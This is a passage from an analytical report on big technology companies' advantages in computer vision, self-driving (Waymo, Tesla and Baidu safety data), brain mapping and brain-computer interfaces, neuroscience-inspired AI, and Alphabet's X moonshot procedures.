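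A start-up can download V-JEPA 2's open weights and adapt the model, but it depends on Meta to release the next version unless it can pay for the training itself. Running a model like Genie for many people at once also takes a lot of compute, because it has to continuously generate new images for each user. The large companies' advantage in vision may therefore come more from their data centres than from secret methods.

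Published research helps the methods spread, and most of it does not have industry funding. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for company funding. The share with such funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

Vision papers made up 27% of the industry-funded papers in the study, or about 1,300 of about 4,800. The two vision conferences had roughly 14,000 papers in total, so industry funded only about 9% of them.

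These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding and companies also provide computers and data. The share is much higher when counted by authorship. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. Their figure covers AI as a whole, so the share in computer vision could differ.

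Industry-funded papers also have disproportionate influence. The median one had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. This comparison is less reliable because they divided each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by its number of papers. The h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the method favours the smallest group, which here is industry.

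The fall after 2020 may mean that companies published less at conferences, not that they did less research. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that companies released reports on important models on their own websites or as preprints. Such reports can leave out whatever the company wants to keep secret.

### Waymo, Tesla and Baidu

Self-driving data is harder to replicate than data in any other area of computer vision. A developer needs recordings of rare and dangerous events, made with its own sensors, along with a record of what its car did and what happened next. The internet has plenty of traffic video, but almost none of it meets these requirements.

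Waymo, an Alphabet company with some outside investors, leads self-driving in the United States. Tesla started its robotaxi service in 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, and Baidu runs China's main service, Apollo Go. Baidu's figures below are from 2025, so they probably understate its present size.

| | Waymo | Tesla's robotaxis | Baidu's Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Over 4,000 | Over 1,300 | Over 1,000 |
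| Distance with no human driver or safety monitor | 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | 3.1 million miles to 18 October 2026 | About 87 million miles to October 2025 |
| Rides a week | Over 500,000 | No comparable figure | About 250,000 |
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar |

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. Elon Musk considered lidar and radar too expensive and unnecessary, according to Boshouwers in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*. Tesla's cars have to estimate distance from camera images alone, and sun or fog can blind the cameras. The advantage is that Tesla can collect video from ordinary cars its customers have bought.

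Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive about two million miles a week. That figure must be too low, because Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June, or nearly four million a week. In California alone, it drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, or about 2.5 million a week, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard, which is expensive for a taxi company, although the cars still record video when empty.

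On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether these included miles with a safety monitor, but they probably did. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Tesla's own counter showed 3.6 million unsupervised miles on 25 October, up about half a million in a week. To reach 10 million by 2 December, the cars would have needed to average about 1.2 million unsupervised miles a week, more than twice that rate.

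Fleet registration counts can also be misleading. In November, Texas had 1,507 Tesla and 1,321 Waymo vehicles registered for driverless operation, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But a registered car may not be carrying passengers, and Waymo has thousands more cars in other states.

### How good the safety evidence is

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

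The human figures come from police reports of crashes on streets other than freeways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles that Waymo drove from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that the rate of crashes with injuries was 81%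 lower, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Some critics object that new cars with automatic emergency braking would compare well with the average car, which is older, whatever software drove them. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car.

Tesla reports that its robotaxis injured nobody in 3.1 million miles, while human drivers would have had 9.1 crashes with injuries. But Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of who was at fault.

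The distance is also short. At Waymo's rate, a fleet would average about two crashes with injuries in 3.1 million miles, and would have none about one time in eight. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, it would average fewer than one crash with a serious injury over that distance. Tesla's record is therefore encouraging about minor injuries, but provides very little evidence about serious ones.

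Tesla's earlier record was worse. Boshouwers reports nine collisions in 500,000 miles between June and November 2025, or 18 per million miles, even with safety monitors aboard. Waymo reported 6 per million in California in the third quarter of 2026. Both counts include minor bumps, but the comparison is rough because nine collisions are too few for a precise rate and the two companies' cars drove on different streets.

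Tesla also publishes results for Full Self-Driving, the system in its customers' cars, which a person has to supervise. *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026) reports more than 16 billion kilometres driven with the system and a claim that it is seven times safer than human driving. The comparison measures the system and an attentive person together, so it can't show how safe the car would be alone. Tesla acknowledges that differences between its own data and the government's could skew the comparison in either direction.

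### What a rival can and cannot copy

Tesla's 16 billion kilometres (about 10 billion miles) is 37 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver. Yet Waymo runs the larger driverless service and has much better evidence of safety, so the quantity of recordings is not decisive. Tesla's recordings come only from cameras, and on supervised trips a person takes over in many of the situations where it would be most useful to know what the system would have done.

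Waymo's recordings are fewer but contain more of these situations. In the third quarter, its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles. Each request identifies a situation that was difficult for the software, and the staff's response can show what the software should have done. No rival can buy this record or reconstruct it from published papers.

Waymo shares some data with researchers. One of its public datasets, made for studying how other road users move, contains about 570 hours of driving. Waymo's 4,000 cars would record that much in under ten minutes if they were all on the road.

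Common ownership has helped here as well. In February 2026, Waymo adapted DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving, the kind of combination within Alphabet that some people expected in 2014. The simulation could help most with events that even a large fleet rarely records. Waymo can also check it against its own driving recordings, which an outside company with the same world model would not have. The carmaker Rivian has also brought simulation in-house, buying the simulation company Third Dimension to test its self-driving software.

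Newcomers can catch up faster than Waymo's head start suggests. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla claimed the same distance about 18 months after its service began, though many of those miles may have had a monitor aboard. Tesla started with better models and chips than Waymo had in 2010, and with years of video from customers' cars. A start-up today could get comparable models and rent the chips, but it would not have a fleet of customers' cars to collect video.

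## Neuroscience and brain interfaces

Exclusive data is less of an advantage in some parts of brain science than in self-driving. Waymo keeps most of its driving recordings private, but anyone can download the largest complete map of an animal's nervous system, because the charity that led the mapping project published it.

Large technology companies do three separate kinds of work that people tend to group as neuroscience. Google helps map how nerve cells connect. Meta decodes electrical signals from living brains and muscles. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, has used ideas from brain research in its AI programs. Success in one does not imply success in another. A map of dead tissue cannot show what the animal was thinking, and a programmer can use an idea from a published rat study without having any brain data.

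### Mapping brain tissue

Connectomics is the mapping of the nerve cells in brain tissue and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which has four steps.

1. Slice. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick.
2. Image. An electron microscope photographs each section in enough detail to show the synapses, where one nerve cell passes signals to another.
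3. Trace. Software lines up the images and follows each cell from one section to the next to reconstruct its shape.
4. Proofread. People correct the places where the software has split one cell in two or joined two cells together.

Google's main contribution is to the third step. Its flood-filling network starts from one point inside a cell, identifies which neighbouring points belong to the same cell, and continues outwards until the cell is full. Google Research's *Enabling modern connectomics* credits the method with a tenfold gain in accuracy over earlier software. Google also gives away Neuroglancer, a program for viewing the finished maps.

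Other institutions usually do the rest of the work. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord that took a decade of collaboration. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American medical charity, led the project through its Janelia Research Campus, whose experts proofread the map. To map a sample of human cortex, a Harvard laboratory sliced and imaged tissue that surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient, and Google traced the cells.

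| Map | Year | Size | Synapses | Share of the brain | Who traced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons | Several thousand | All | Cambridge researchers, by hand |
| Half of a female fly's brain | 2020 | 25,000 neurons | 21 million | Half | Google |
| Female fly's brain | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons | Over 50 million | All | Princeton |
| Human cortex sample | 2024 | 50,000 cells, about 16,000 of them neurons | 130 million | 0.00007% | Google |
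| Mouse cortex sample | 2025 | 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons | 523 million | 0.2% | Princeton |
| Male fly's brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,000 neurons | 125 million | All | Google |

Januszewski and Jain call the male fly's map the largest by number of neurons. The mouse sample, available online through MICrONS Explorer, has four times as many synapses but covers a tiny part of one brain. The mouse and human samples are also much less reliable than the fly maps, because people have corrected only a small fraction of the mouse neurons and 104 of the 16,000 human ones.

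The table also shows that Google has competition in tracing. Princeton researchers did the tracing for two of the largest maps. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, paid for the mouse project in the hope that the brain's wiring would suggest better machine-learning methods. If Google stopped helping, the field would slow but continue.

Proofreading is the slowest step in mapping a brain. In early 2026 Google Research reported that training its software on artificial neuron shapes reduced errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a complete mouse brain. If the work falls in proportion to the errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years without the improvement. The total cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that rate, a mouse's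 70 million or so neurons would cost $7 billion, about what Amazon agreed to pay for Decart. The real figure would probably be higher, since mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated. Any of the conglomerates could afford it, but none has announced a plan to do it alone.

### Decoding the brain without surgery

Meta's Brain2Qwerty tries to work out what people are typing from brain signals recorded outside the head. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 healthy volunteers as they typed Spanish sentences they had just read. Some were recorded with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, others with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses a scanner to measure the brain's weak magnetic fields, and a few with both.

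The program has three stages. The first guesses each key from half a second of brain signal, the second revises these guesses using the rest of the sentence, and the third uses a small language model to turn the result into likely Spanish. With MEG, the program got 32% of characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best volunteer. With EEG, it got 67% wrong, and the output rarely made sense.

When Brain2Qwerty chose the wrong letter, it tended to choose one close to the right key on the keyboard, which suggests that it mainly detects the brain's commands to the fingers rather than thoughts in the ordinary sense. Its language model then corrects many errors, including the typist's own. When one volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", the program produced the intended sentence, "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS".

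The rhythm of typing explains very little of the program's accuracy. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG signals with artificial ones that kept the timing. Accuracy, averaged equally over all characters, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected from guessing.

The second version of Brain2Qwerty used fewer people and recorded each for longer. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences. The program got 39% of words wrong on average, and 22% for the best volunteer, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled. That favours an organisation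 with a large budget, although each further gain requires twice as much recording as the last.

Accounts conflict on whether the second version works in real time. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes it as able to decode sentences in real time from raw signals. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reported that it must wait until the person stops typing and needs to know when each key was pressed. The first version had to wait for the whole sentence, so the article may have confused the two versions. Either way, the scanner fills a room, and the program learns from people typing, which the paralysed patients it might help cannot do.

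Meta has released the training code for both versions. Its partner, a research centre in the Basque Country, has released the recordings from the first version under a licence that bars commercial use. Meta did not announce a release of the second, larger set of recordings. Another company could still repeat the study by paying volunteers and renting time on a scanner, since it would need only nine people for ten hours each.

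### Meta's wristband

Meta's main commercial effort in this area is a wristband that picks up electrical signals from muscles. *Meta Shows Off Its Promised Mind-Reading Wristband, After Canceling Its Brain-Computer Interface* reported that the company had dropped work on a head-mounted device that would read the brain with light, in favor of the wristband, which a spokesperson said had "a nearer-term path to market". The "Mind-Reading" in the title is misleading, as Meta (2025) acknowledges that the wristband does not sense signals from the brain. Meta has sold a version of it with a pair of smart glasses since September 2025.

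The same gesture produces different signals in different people, and even in one person after the wristband has moved. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, first trained a separate model for each of 100 people. For 98% of them, their own model worked better than any of the other 99. The researchers then pooled recordings from many more people, up to 6,627 depending on the task, and trained models that worked for new users without any adjustment. These users could write by moving their fingers as if holding a pen, at a median of 20.9 words a minute.

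Meta's wristband is a better example of a data advantage than Brain2Qwerty. Errors fell predictably as Meta added participants, and a rival that wanted an equally general model would have to record a similar number of people. Customers who wear the device could also supply Meta with data, as Tesla's customers do through their cars. But the advantage is in controlling glasses and computers, and recordings of finger movements are unlikely to help anyone build advanced AI.

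### Neuralink and its rivals

Implants record more precise signals than any device outside the skull. None of the three American companies below has permission to sell its implant. The companies reported most of the figures themselves.

| Company | People implanted | Stage in late 2026 | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Over 30 | Approval to begin a pivotal trial | Private, co-founded by Elon Musk |
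| Synchron | 10 with the first version, and some with the second | Second version's trial paused | Private; investors include Khosla Ventures and the funds of Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos |
| Paradromics | First long-term implant in June 2026 | Early feasibility study at three hospitals | Private |

In late November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the study would last. A robot inserts Neuralink's flexible threads into the brain, where they record the activity of neurons involved in movement. Software turns this activity into commands for a computer.

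Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Neuralink claims that several could control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. This is a large improvement for people who cannot move their hands.

Synchron implants its device without opening the skull. The device, a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open, travels through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the part of the brain that controls movement. Six Americans took part in an early trial, and Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reported no serious device-related side effects in the brain or blood vessels. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), citing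 Wired, reports that Synchron paused its trial of the newer version because of a fault in the cable between the implant and its electronics. Investors valued Synchron at nearly $1 billion in late 2025, while private trades in mid-2026 valued Neuralink at up to $42 billion.

Paradromics (2026) records from individual neurons and aims to restore speech. Its first participant can now make phone calls with a synthesised voice.

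Stimulating the brain is an older business than reading its activity. For decades, companies such as Medtronic have sold implants that use electrical pulses to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. No large technology company leads in brain stimulation.

Frontier developers are linked to brain implants through shared leaders and investments. Musk runs both Neuralink and SpaceX, whose AI unit is a frontier developer. In January 2026, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up co-founded by its chief executive, Sam Altman. These links give a developer early knowledge of the technology, but it is hard to see how the recordings would improve its models. If all thirty of Neuralink's participants produced ten bits a second for 17 hours, their decoded commands would total about 2.3 megabytes a day, or the text of a few novels. The raw signals are far larger, but they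 come mostly from small areas that control movement, and participants agreed to share them for medical research.

### Experience replay and the debt to neuroscience

People who argue that technology companies gain from brain science usually point to ideas the companies have borrowed from it. For example, DeepMind's designers described experience replay, one of the main parts of their Atari-playing program, as biologically inspired.

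The program learns to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future score it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it adjusts this estimate towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the points it has just won, *s*′ is the new situation and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The factor γ, slightly below one, makes later points count for less. Learning from moves in the order they happen works badly, because one frame of a game looks almost the same as the next. The network adapts to whatever is on the screen at that moment and loses what it learned earlier.

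DeepMind solved this by storing up to a million recent moves and training the network on small random samples of them, a method called replay. In the 2015 paper in *Nature*, the program scored about 317 at the game *Breakout* with replay and about 10 without it.

Brains seem to do something similar. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton studied cells in the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found that cells that had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. According to a theory published the next year, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex so that the cortex can learn new things gradually without overwriting old ones. DeepMind's designers cited this research.

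But the engineering idea came first. In 1992 the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described experience replay as a way for learning programs to get more out of each experience. DeepMind's first Atari paper, in 2013, credited Lin and justified the method on practical grounds. In 2016 DeepMind showed that it could do without replay. It ran sixteen copies of a game at once, so that the network learned from different situations simultaneously, and got better results than the original program in half the training time, on an ordinary processor. The brain's solution was therefore not the only one available to a program, which, unlike a rat, can gather experience in many places at once.

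DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist, and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that studying the brain can inspire new AI methods and validate existing ones. Finding a known method in the brain gives developers reason to think it belongs in a general intelligence and to keep working on it. Replay is a better example of validation than of inspiration. Validation helps a laboratory choose between research directions, but it contributes much less than supplying the method would.

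In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and colleagues pointed out that artificial neural networks took their basic design from the brain, and that convolutional networks, long the standard for processing images, drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats. They argued that AI still lacks abilities that all animals share, such as moving competently through an unfamiliar place. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as skillfully as a real beaver.

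*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, is the best-known statement of the opposing view. Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers who tried to build in human knowledge eventually lost to those who used general methods with more computation. The history of computer vision supports his argument. Convolutional networks existed in the 1980s, but they only took over the field after 2012, when researchers trained a large one on graphics chips with over a million labelled images. In 2020 Google researchers found that a transformer, a general type of network first built for translation, could match the best convolutional networks on images if it had enough training data to make up for lacking the structure they borrowed from the cat's visual system.

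The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without neuroscience. Nobody can test whether engineers would have invented neural networks anyway. They did invent replay independently, but replay is a simpler idea than a neural network. The case for neuroscience's influence is strongest for ideas from the 1940s to the 1980s, while most of the progress in language models since 2018 came from more computation, more data and better engineering. Zador's argument about movement is harder to dismiss, since robots still struggle with tasks such as screwing in a light bulb, but recent gains in robotics have also come mostly from larger general models and more recordings.

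### What exclusive control of brain data would change

A company that owned all the best brain data and refused to share it would gain a lead in ordinary AI only if the data contained an important idea, the company's researchers recognised it, and rivals could neither find it nor do without it. Experience replay and convolution both fail the last condition. An idea can also be short enough to state in one sentence, which makes it much harder to keep secret than a set of recordings. A forecaster who expects advanced AI to come from larger models should therefore give brain data almost no weight.

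For someone who expects AI to come through whole-brain emulation, brain scans are essential data, because a company without one would have no emulation to run. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style, but its answer about a childhood event that the diary left out would probably be made up. An emulation would reproduce the brain's processes, so it would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

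Emulating a brain requires a map of it, recordings of its activity and a computer model that combines the two. Recording is furthest behind. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual cells. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons, at speeds too slow to catch every signal. A map alone cannot fill this gap, because it shows which cells connect but little about how strongly they affect each other. Researchers also do not know which biological details an emulation can leave out.

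Computing power may be less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of one mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit in the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Google owned the equivalent of nearly five million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A more detailed model could need far more memory. The estimate is for copying a brain, which is separate from using the brain's computing power as a yardstick for ordinary AI.

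Storage is more demanding. Images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over a million times as much as the human cortex sample. The best compression methods might reduce this by a factor of 128, to around 20 exabytes. Companies with enormous data centres would have an advantage, and Google would also benefit from its tracing software.

Skilled people may be the easiest resource for one company to control. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Hiring all of them at $1 million a year each would cost under $500 million a year, far less than several of the recent AI deals. This could delay the company's rivals by years, but it might also slow the company's own work, because the field has relied on maps and tools that many institutions improved together.

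Any such lead is a remote prospect because a complete map of a human brain is still far off. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that the roundworm's 302 neurons took 16 years to map. Between that map in 1986 and the male fly's in 2026, the record number of neurons mapped doubled about every 4.4 years. A human brain is 19 more doublings away, so at that rate the map would be finished around 2110. At the faster pace since 2020, one doubling every 2.2 years, it would be finished in the late 2060s. At today's $100 per neuron the map would cost $8.6 trillion, so both dates assume that costs keep falling steeply. An emulation would also need the recordings.

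Better AI could considerably shorten the work of mapping a human brain, since AI already traces the neurons and could take over most of the proofreading. But AI good enough to map and model a human brain in a few years might already match skilled people at most intellectual work. In that case, emulation would arrive after advanced AI, and owning the brain data would not have determined who built advanced AI.

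## How moonshot projects are organised inside large companies

Mapping a human brain could take decades, and few investors will wait that long for a return. A company with a profitable main business can fund the work for that long, but whether it does depends partly on how it organises its moonshot projects. Large companies use four main forms, which differ in where the money comes from, who decides what the team does, how much outsiders learn about the work and how a project can leave the company.

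| Form | Money | Authority | Secrecy | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project factory (Alphabet's X) | The parent's, in small steps | The factory's managers, using tests agreed with the team | Early projects private, though one outside fund now sees them first | Closure, a move into Google, or a new company |
| Protected lab (DeepMind, 2014–2023) | The parent covers the losses | The founders choose the research, but the parent keeps legal control | Much of the research published | Only with the parent's consent |
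| Product lab (Google DeepMind since 2023, Meta Superintelligence Labs) | The parent's main AI budget | The parent's chief executive | More research held back | None for the lab, though staff leave for rivals and start-ups |
| Spin-out (Waymo, recent X projects) | Outside investors, often with the parent | Its own board, which the parent may still control | Investors see its plans and accounts | Sale or stock-market listing |

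### X's procedure

Google founded X in 2010 to develop technologies that might become large businesses. *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual*, by X's head, Astro Teller (2016), describes how an idea moves through the laboratory.

1. Proposal. The idea must address a problem that affects millions of people, rely on a radical technology and have some hope of working within five to ten years. Investigators get a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to look for its biggest risks. Dozens of ideas end here.
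2. Prototype. Two or so people spend a few months building the hardest part. They also have to show on paper that the idea could support a large business. Only a handful of ideas pass.
3. Foundry. For about a year, a team of fewer than ten works on the remaining risks. X added this stage in 2015 and expected to close about half of the projects in it.
4. Full project. X hires a general manager and turns the project's biggest risks into milestones. The team gets more money or staff when it removes a major risk, but not for making progress on the easy parts.
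5. Graduation or closure. A successful project moves into Google, becomes a separate Alphabet company or leaves altogether.

When a project starts, the team also agrees on "kill signals", results that would mean it should stop. Foghorn, a project to make carbon-neutral fuel from seawater, ended this way. Its team could make the fuel but closed the project because it saw no way to match the price of petrol within the time allowed.

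X tells its teams to start with the part most likely to fail. *Tackle the Monkey First* (Teller, 2016) gives the example of teaching a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. A team that builds the pedestal first has something to show the boss, but the work is wasted if the monkey never learns to talk.

Most employees have good reason not to report that their own project is hopeless, so X rewards those who do. In a 2016 TED talk, Teller said the laboratory had paid a bonus to every member of the teams that ended their projects. The method seems to have changed little since then. DLD News reported in 2025 that X still gave new ideas small budgets and expected teams to disprove them quickly. In PodRocket's *Train the Monkey First*, Teller recommends approving every idea and stopping most of them soon afterwards.

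### The value of an early test

An invented example shows why the order of the work matters so much. Suppose a project costs 100, has a 5% chance of success and pays 1,000 if it succeeds. Its expected value, the average result over many such projects, is

0.05 × 1,000 − 100 = −50.

A company should therefore turn it down. Now suppose that the first 5 of the 100 pays for a test that stops 80% of the projects that would fail and none that would succeed. Of every hundred projects, 5 would succeed and 95 would fail. The test stops 76 of the failures, so 24 projects continue and spend the remaining 95 each. The expected value becomes

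0.05 × 1,000 − 5 − 0.24 × 95 ≈ +22.

The chance of success is still 5%, but the company no longer pays the full cost of most of the failures.

If the same test came after the team had spent 80, the expected value would be 50 − 80 − 0.24 × 20 ≈ −35. In this example, the project is worth starting only if the test comes before the team has spent about 34, roughly a third of the budget.

The test also has to be accurate, because the expected value would fall to about zero if it stopped half of the projects that would have succeeded. A project factory works best when engineers can say in advance what would count as failure. This is very hard in research on general AI, because nobody knows which early result would show that an approach is hopeless. DeepMind, which had no product when Google bought it, would have struggled to meet X's later requirement of a realistic plan to make money.

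### What X has produced

X's most important contribution to AI was Google Brain. The engineer Jeff Dean co-founded the team in 2011, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. In 2012 its researchers trained a neural network with a billion connections on ten million stills from YouTube videos. This took three days on 16,000 processor cores, far more than most universities could use. Nobody had labelled the images, but one of the network's artificial neurons learned to respond to cats' faces. After further training with labels, the network could sort pictures into 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, which was low but 70% better than the previous best.

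Google Brain then moved from X into Google, where many products came to use its work. Teller told the New York Times in 2015 that Google Brain's value to Google was comparable to the total cost of X. He has an obvious interest in a high estimate and published no calculation. If he was right, one project roughly paid for all the others. A portfolio of long shots should work this way, but a single large success makes it hard to tell whether X chose its projects well or was lucky.

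X's overall success rate is harder to establish. Teller puts it at 2% in *CEO of Alphabet's X, Astro Teller, on what makes a moonshot* (Malik, 2025). But in *Bringing Moonshots to Market* (Teller, 2026), he writes that X evaluates hundreds of ideas a year and aims for a few world-changing projects each decade. Even at 200 ideas a year, 2% would be 40 successes in a decade. The 2% must either include more modest successes or exclude the ideas that X rejects in the first few weeks.

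Several projects that Teller praised in 2016 have since ended. X had licensed a "smart" contact lens to the drug company Novartis, but work on a glucose-measuring lens stopped in 2018. Google stopped selling Glass, its computerised spectacles, in 2023. Loon, which used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access, closed in 2021.

Loon is the most instructive of these because it passed X's tests and became an Alphabet company before it failed. An early milestone was a balloon that could stay up for three months, and the team made lower costs a milestone only after reaching it. Engadget's *Alphabet’s Starlink competitor Taara is spinning off into an independent company* attributes the closure to regulation, but Loon's chief executive said at the time that the company had not found a way to get costs low enough. Foghorn's team asked about cost at the start and stopped early. Loon could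 not have estimated its costs without knowing how long a balloon would last, so the order was reasonable, but it meant the team took on the problem that ended the project late. Taara, another company, uses Loon's lasers to send data between points on the ground.

Alphabet reports the results of Waymo, the drone-delivery company Wing and some smaller businesses together as Other Bets. In the first quarter of 2026, they had revenue of $411 million and an operating loss of $2.1 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet's Most Overlooked Division Just Had a Big Week* (2026). Alphabet can easily afford losses at this rate, which would total $8.4 billion over four quarters, or about 5% of its net income over the previous year. Some of the spending is producing real businesses. Wing has made more than a million deliveries, and part of Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai's pay now depends on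 how Wing and Waymo perform.

### Outside money and new companies

Waymo shows that a conglomerate can fund a project for more than a decade. Google started its self-driving work in 2009 and paid for all of it until 2020, when Waymo raised $3.25 billion in a round that included its first outside investors. In 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the round amounted to about 13% of the company. Alphabet could therefore share the cost and still keep control.

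X now gives up control of smaller projects. In January 2024 it cut dozens of jobs, mostly support staff, and began to look for outside investors, according to 9to5Google's *Alphabet restructuring X to allow for outside funding, results in layoffs* (2024). A Bloomberg report reprinted by The Edge Singapore noted that X had produced "few durable businesses thus far". Teller gives a more favourable explanation, writing that several projects were ready for the market but did not fit inside Google or Alphabet. One of them, Tidal, made technology for fish farms.

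X now offers these projects to Series X Capital, a venture fund that invests only in companies from X. Climateer Invest (2025), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the fund had raised over $500 million and that Alphabet was only a small investor. Most of the money has to come from other investors because, as Teller explained, if Alphabet supplied all of it, the fund and every company it bought into would be part of Alphabet.

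Series X has backed Taara, the supply-chain company Chorus and the housing company Anori. In March 2026 it also led a funding round for Verily, a health company that began at X. Alphabet keeps a share of these companies, so it will profit if they succeed, but it no longer decides what they do. The fund's $500 million is small by Alphabet's standards, and would cover only about three weeks of Other Bets' losses at the early 2026 rate.

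Intrinsic, which makes software for industrial robots, has moved the other way. It spent five years inside X before becoming a separate Alphabet company in 2021 (OODA Loop, *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google*). It joined Google on 25 February 2026, on terms that Alphabet did not disclose (Szkutak, 2026, under the same title). Intrinsic remains a distinct group but now uses Google's Gemini models and works closely with Google DeepMind.

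Alphabet seems to be keeping projects that need its general AI models and letting go of those that don't. Its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, is a partial exception. It began inside DeepMind and depends heavily on AI, yet it was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of up to $50 billion (Deutscher 2026, *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*).

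### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

For nine years after Google bought DeepMind, the lab chose most of its own research while Google paid. Sifted describes the lab as largely independent in this period, free to work on subjects as different as robotics and protein folding. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis even built a hedge fund in secret inside the lab, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer.

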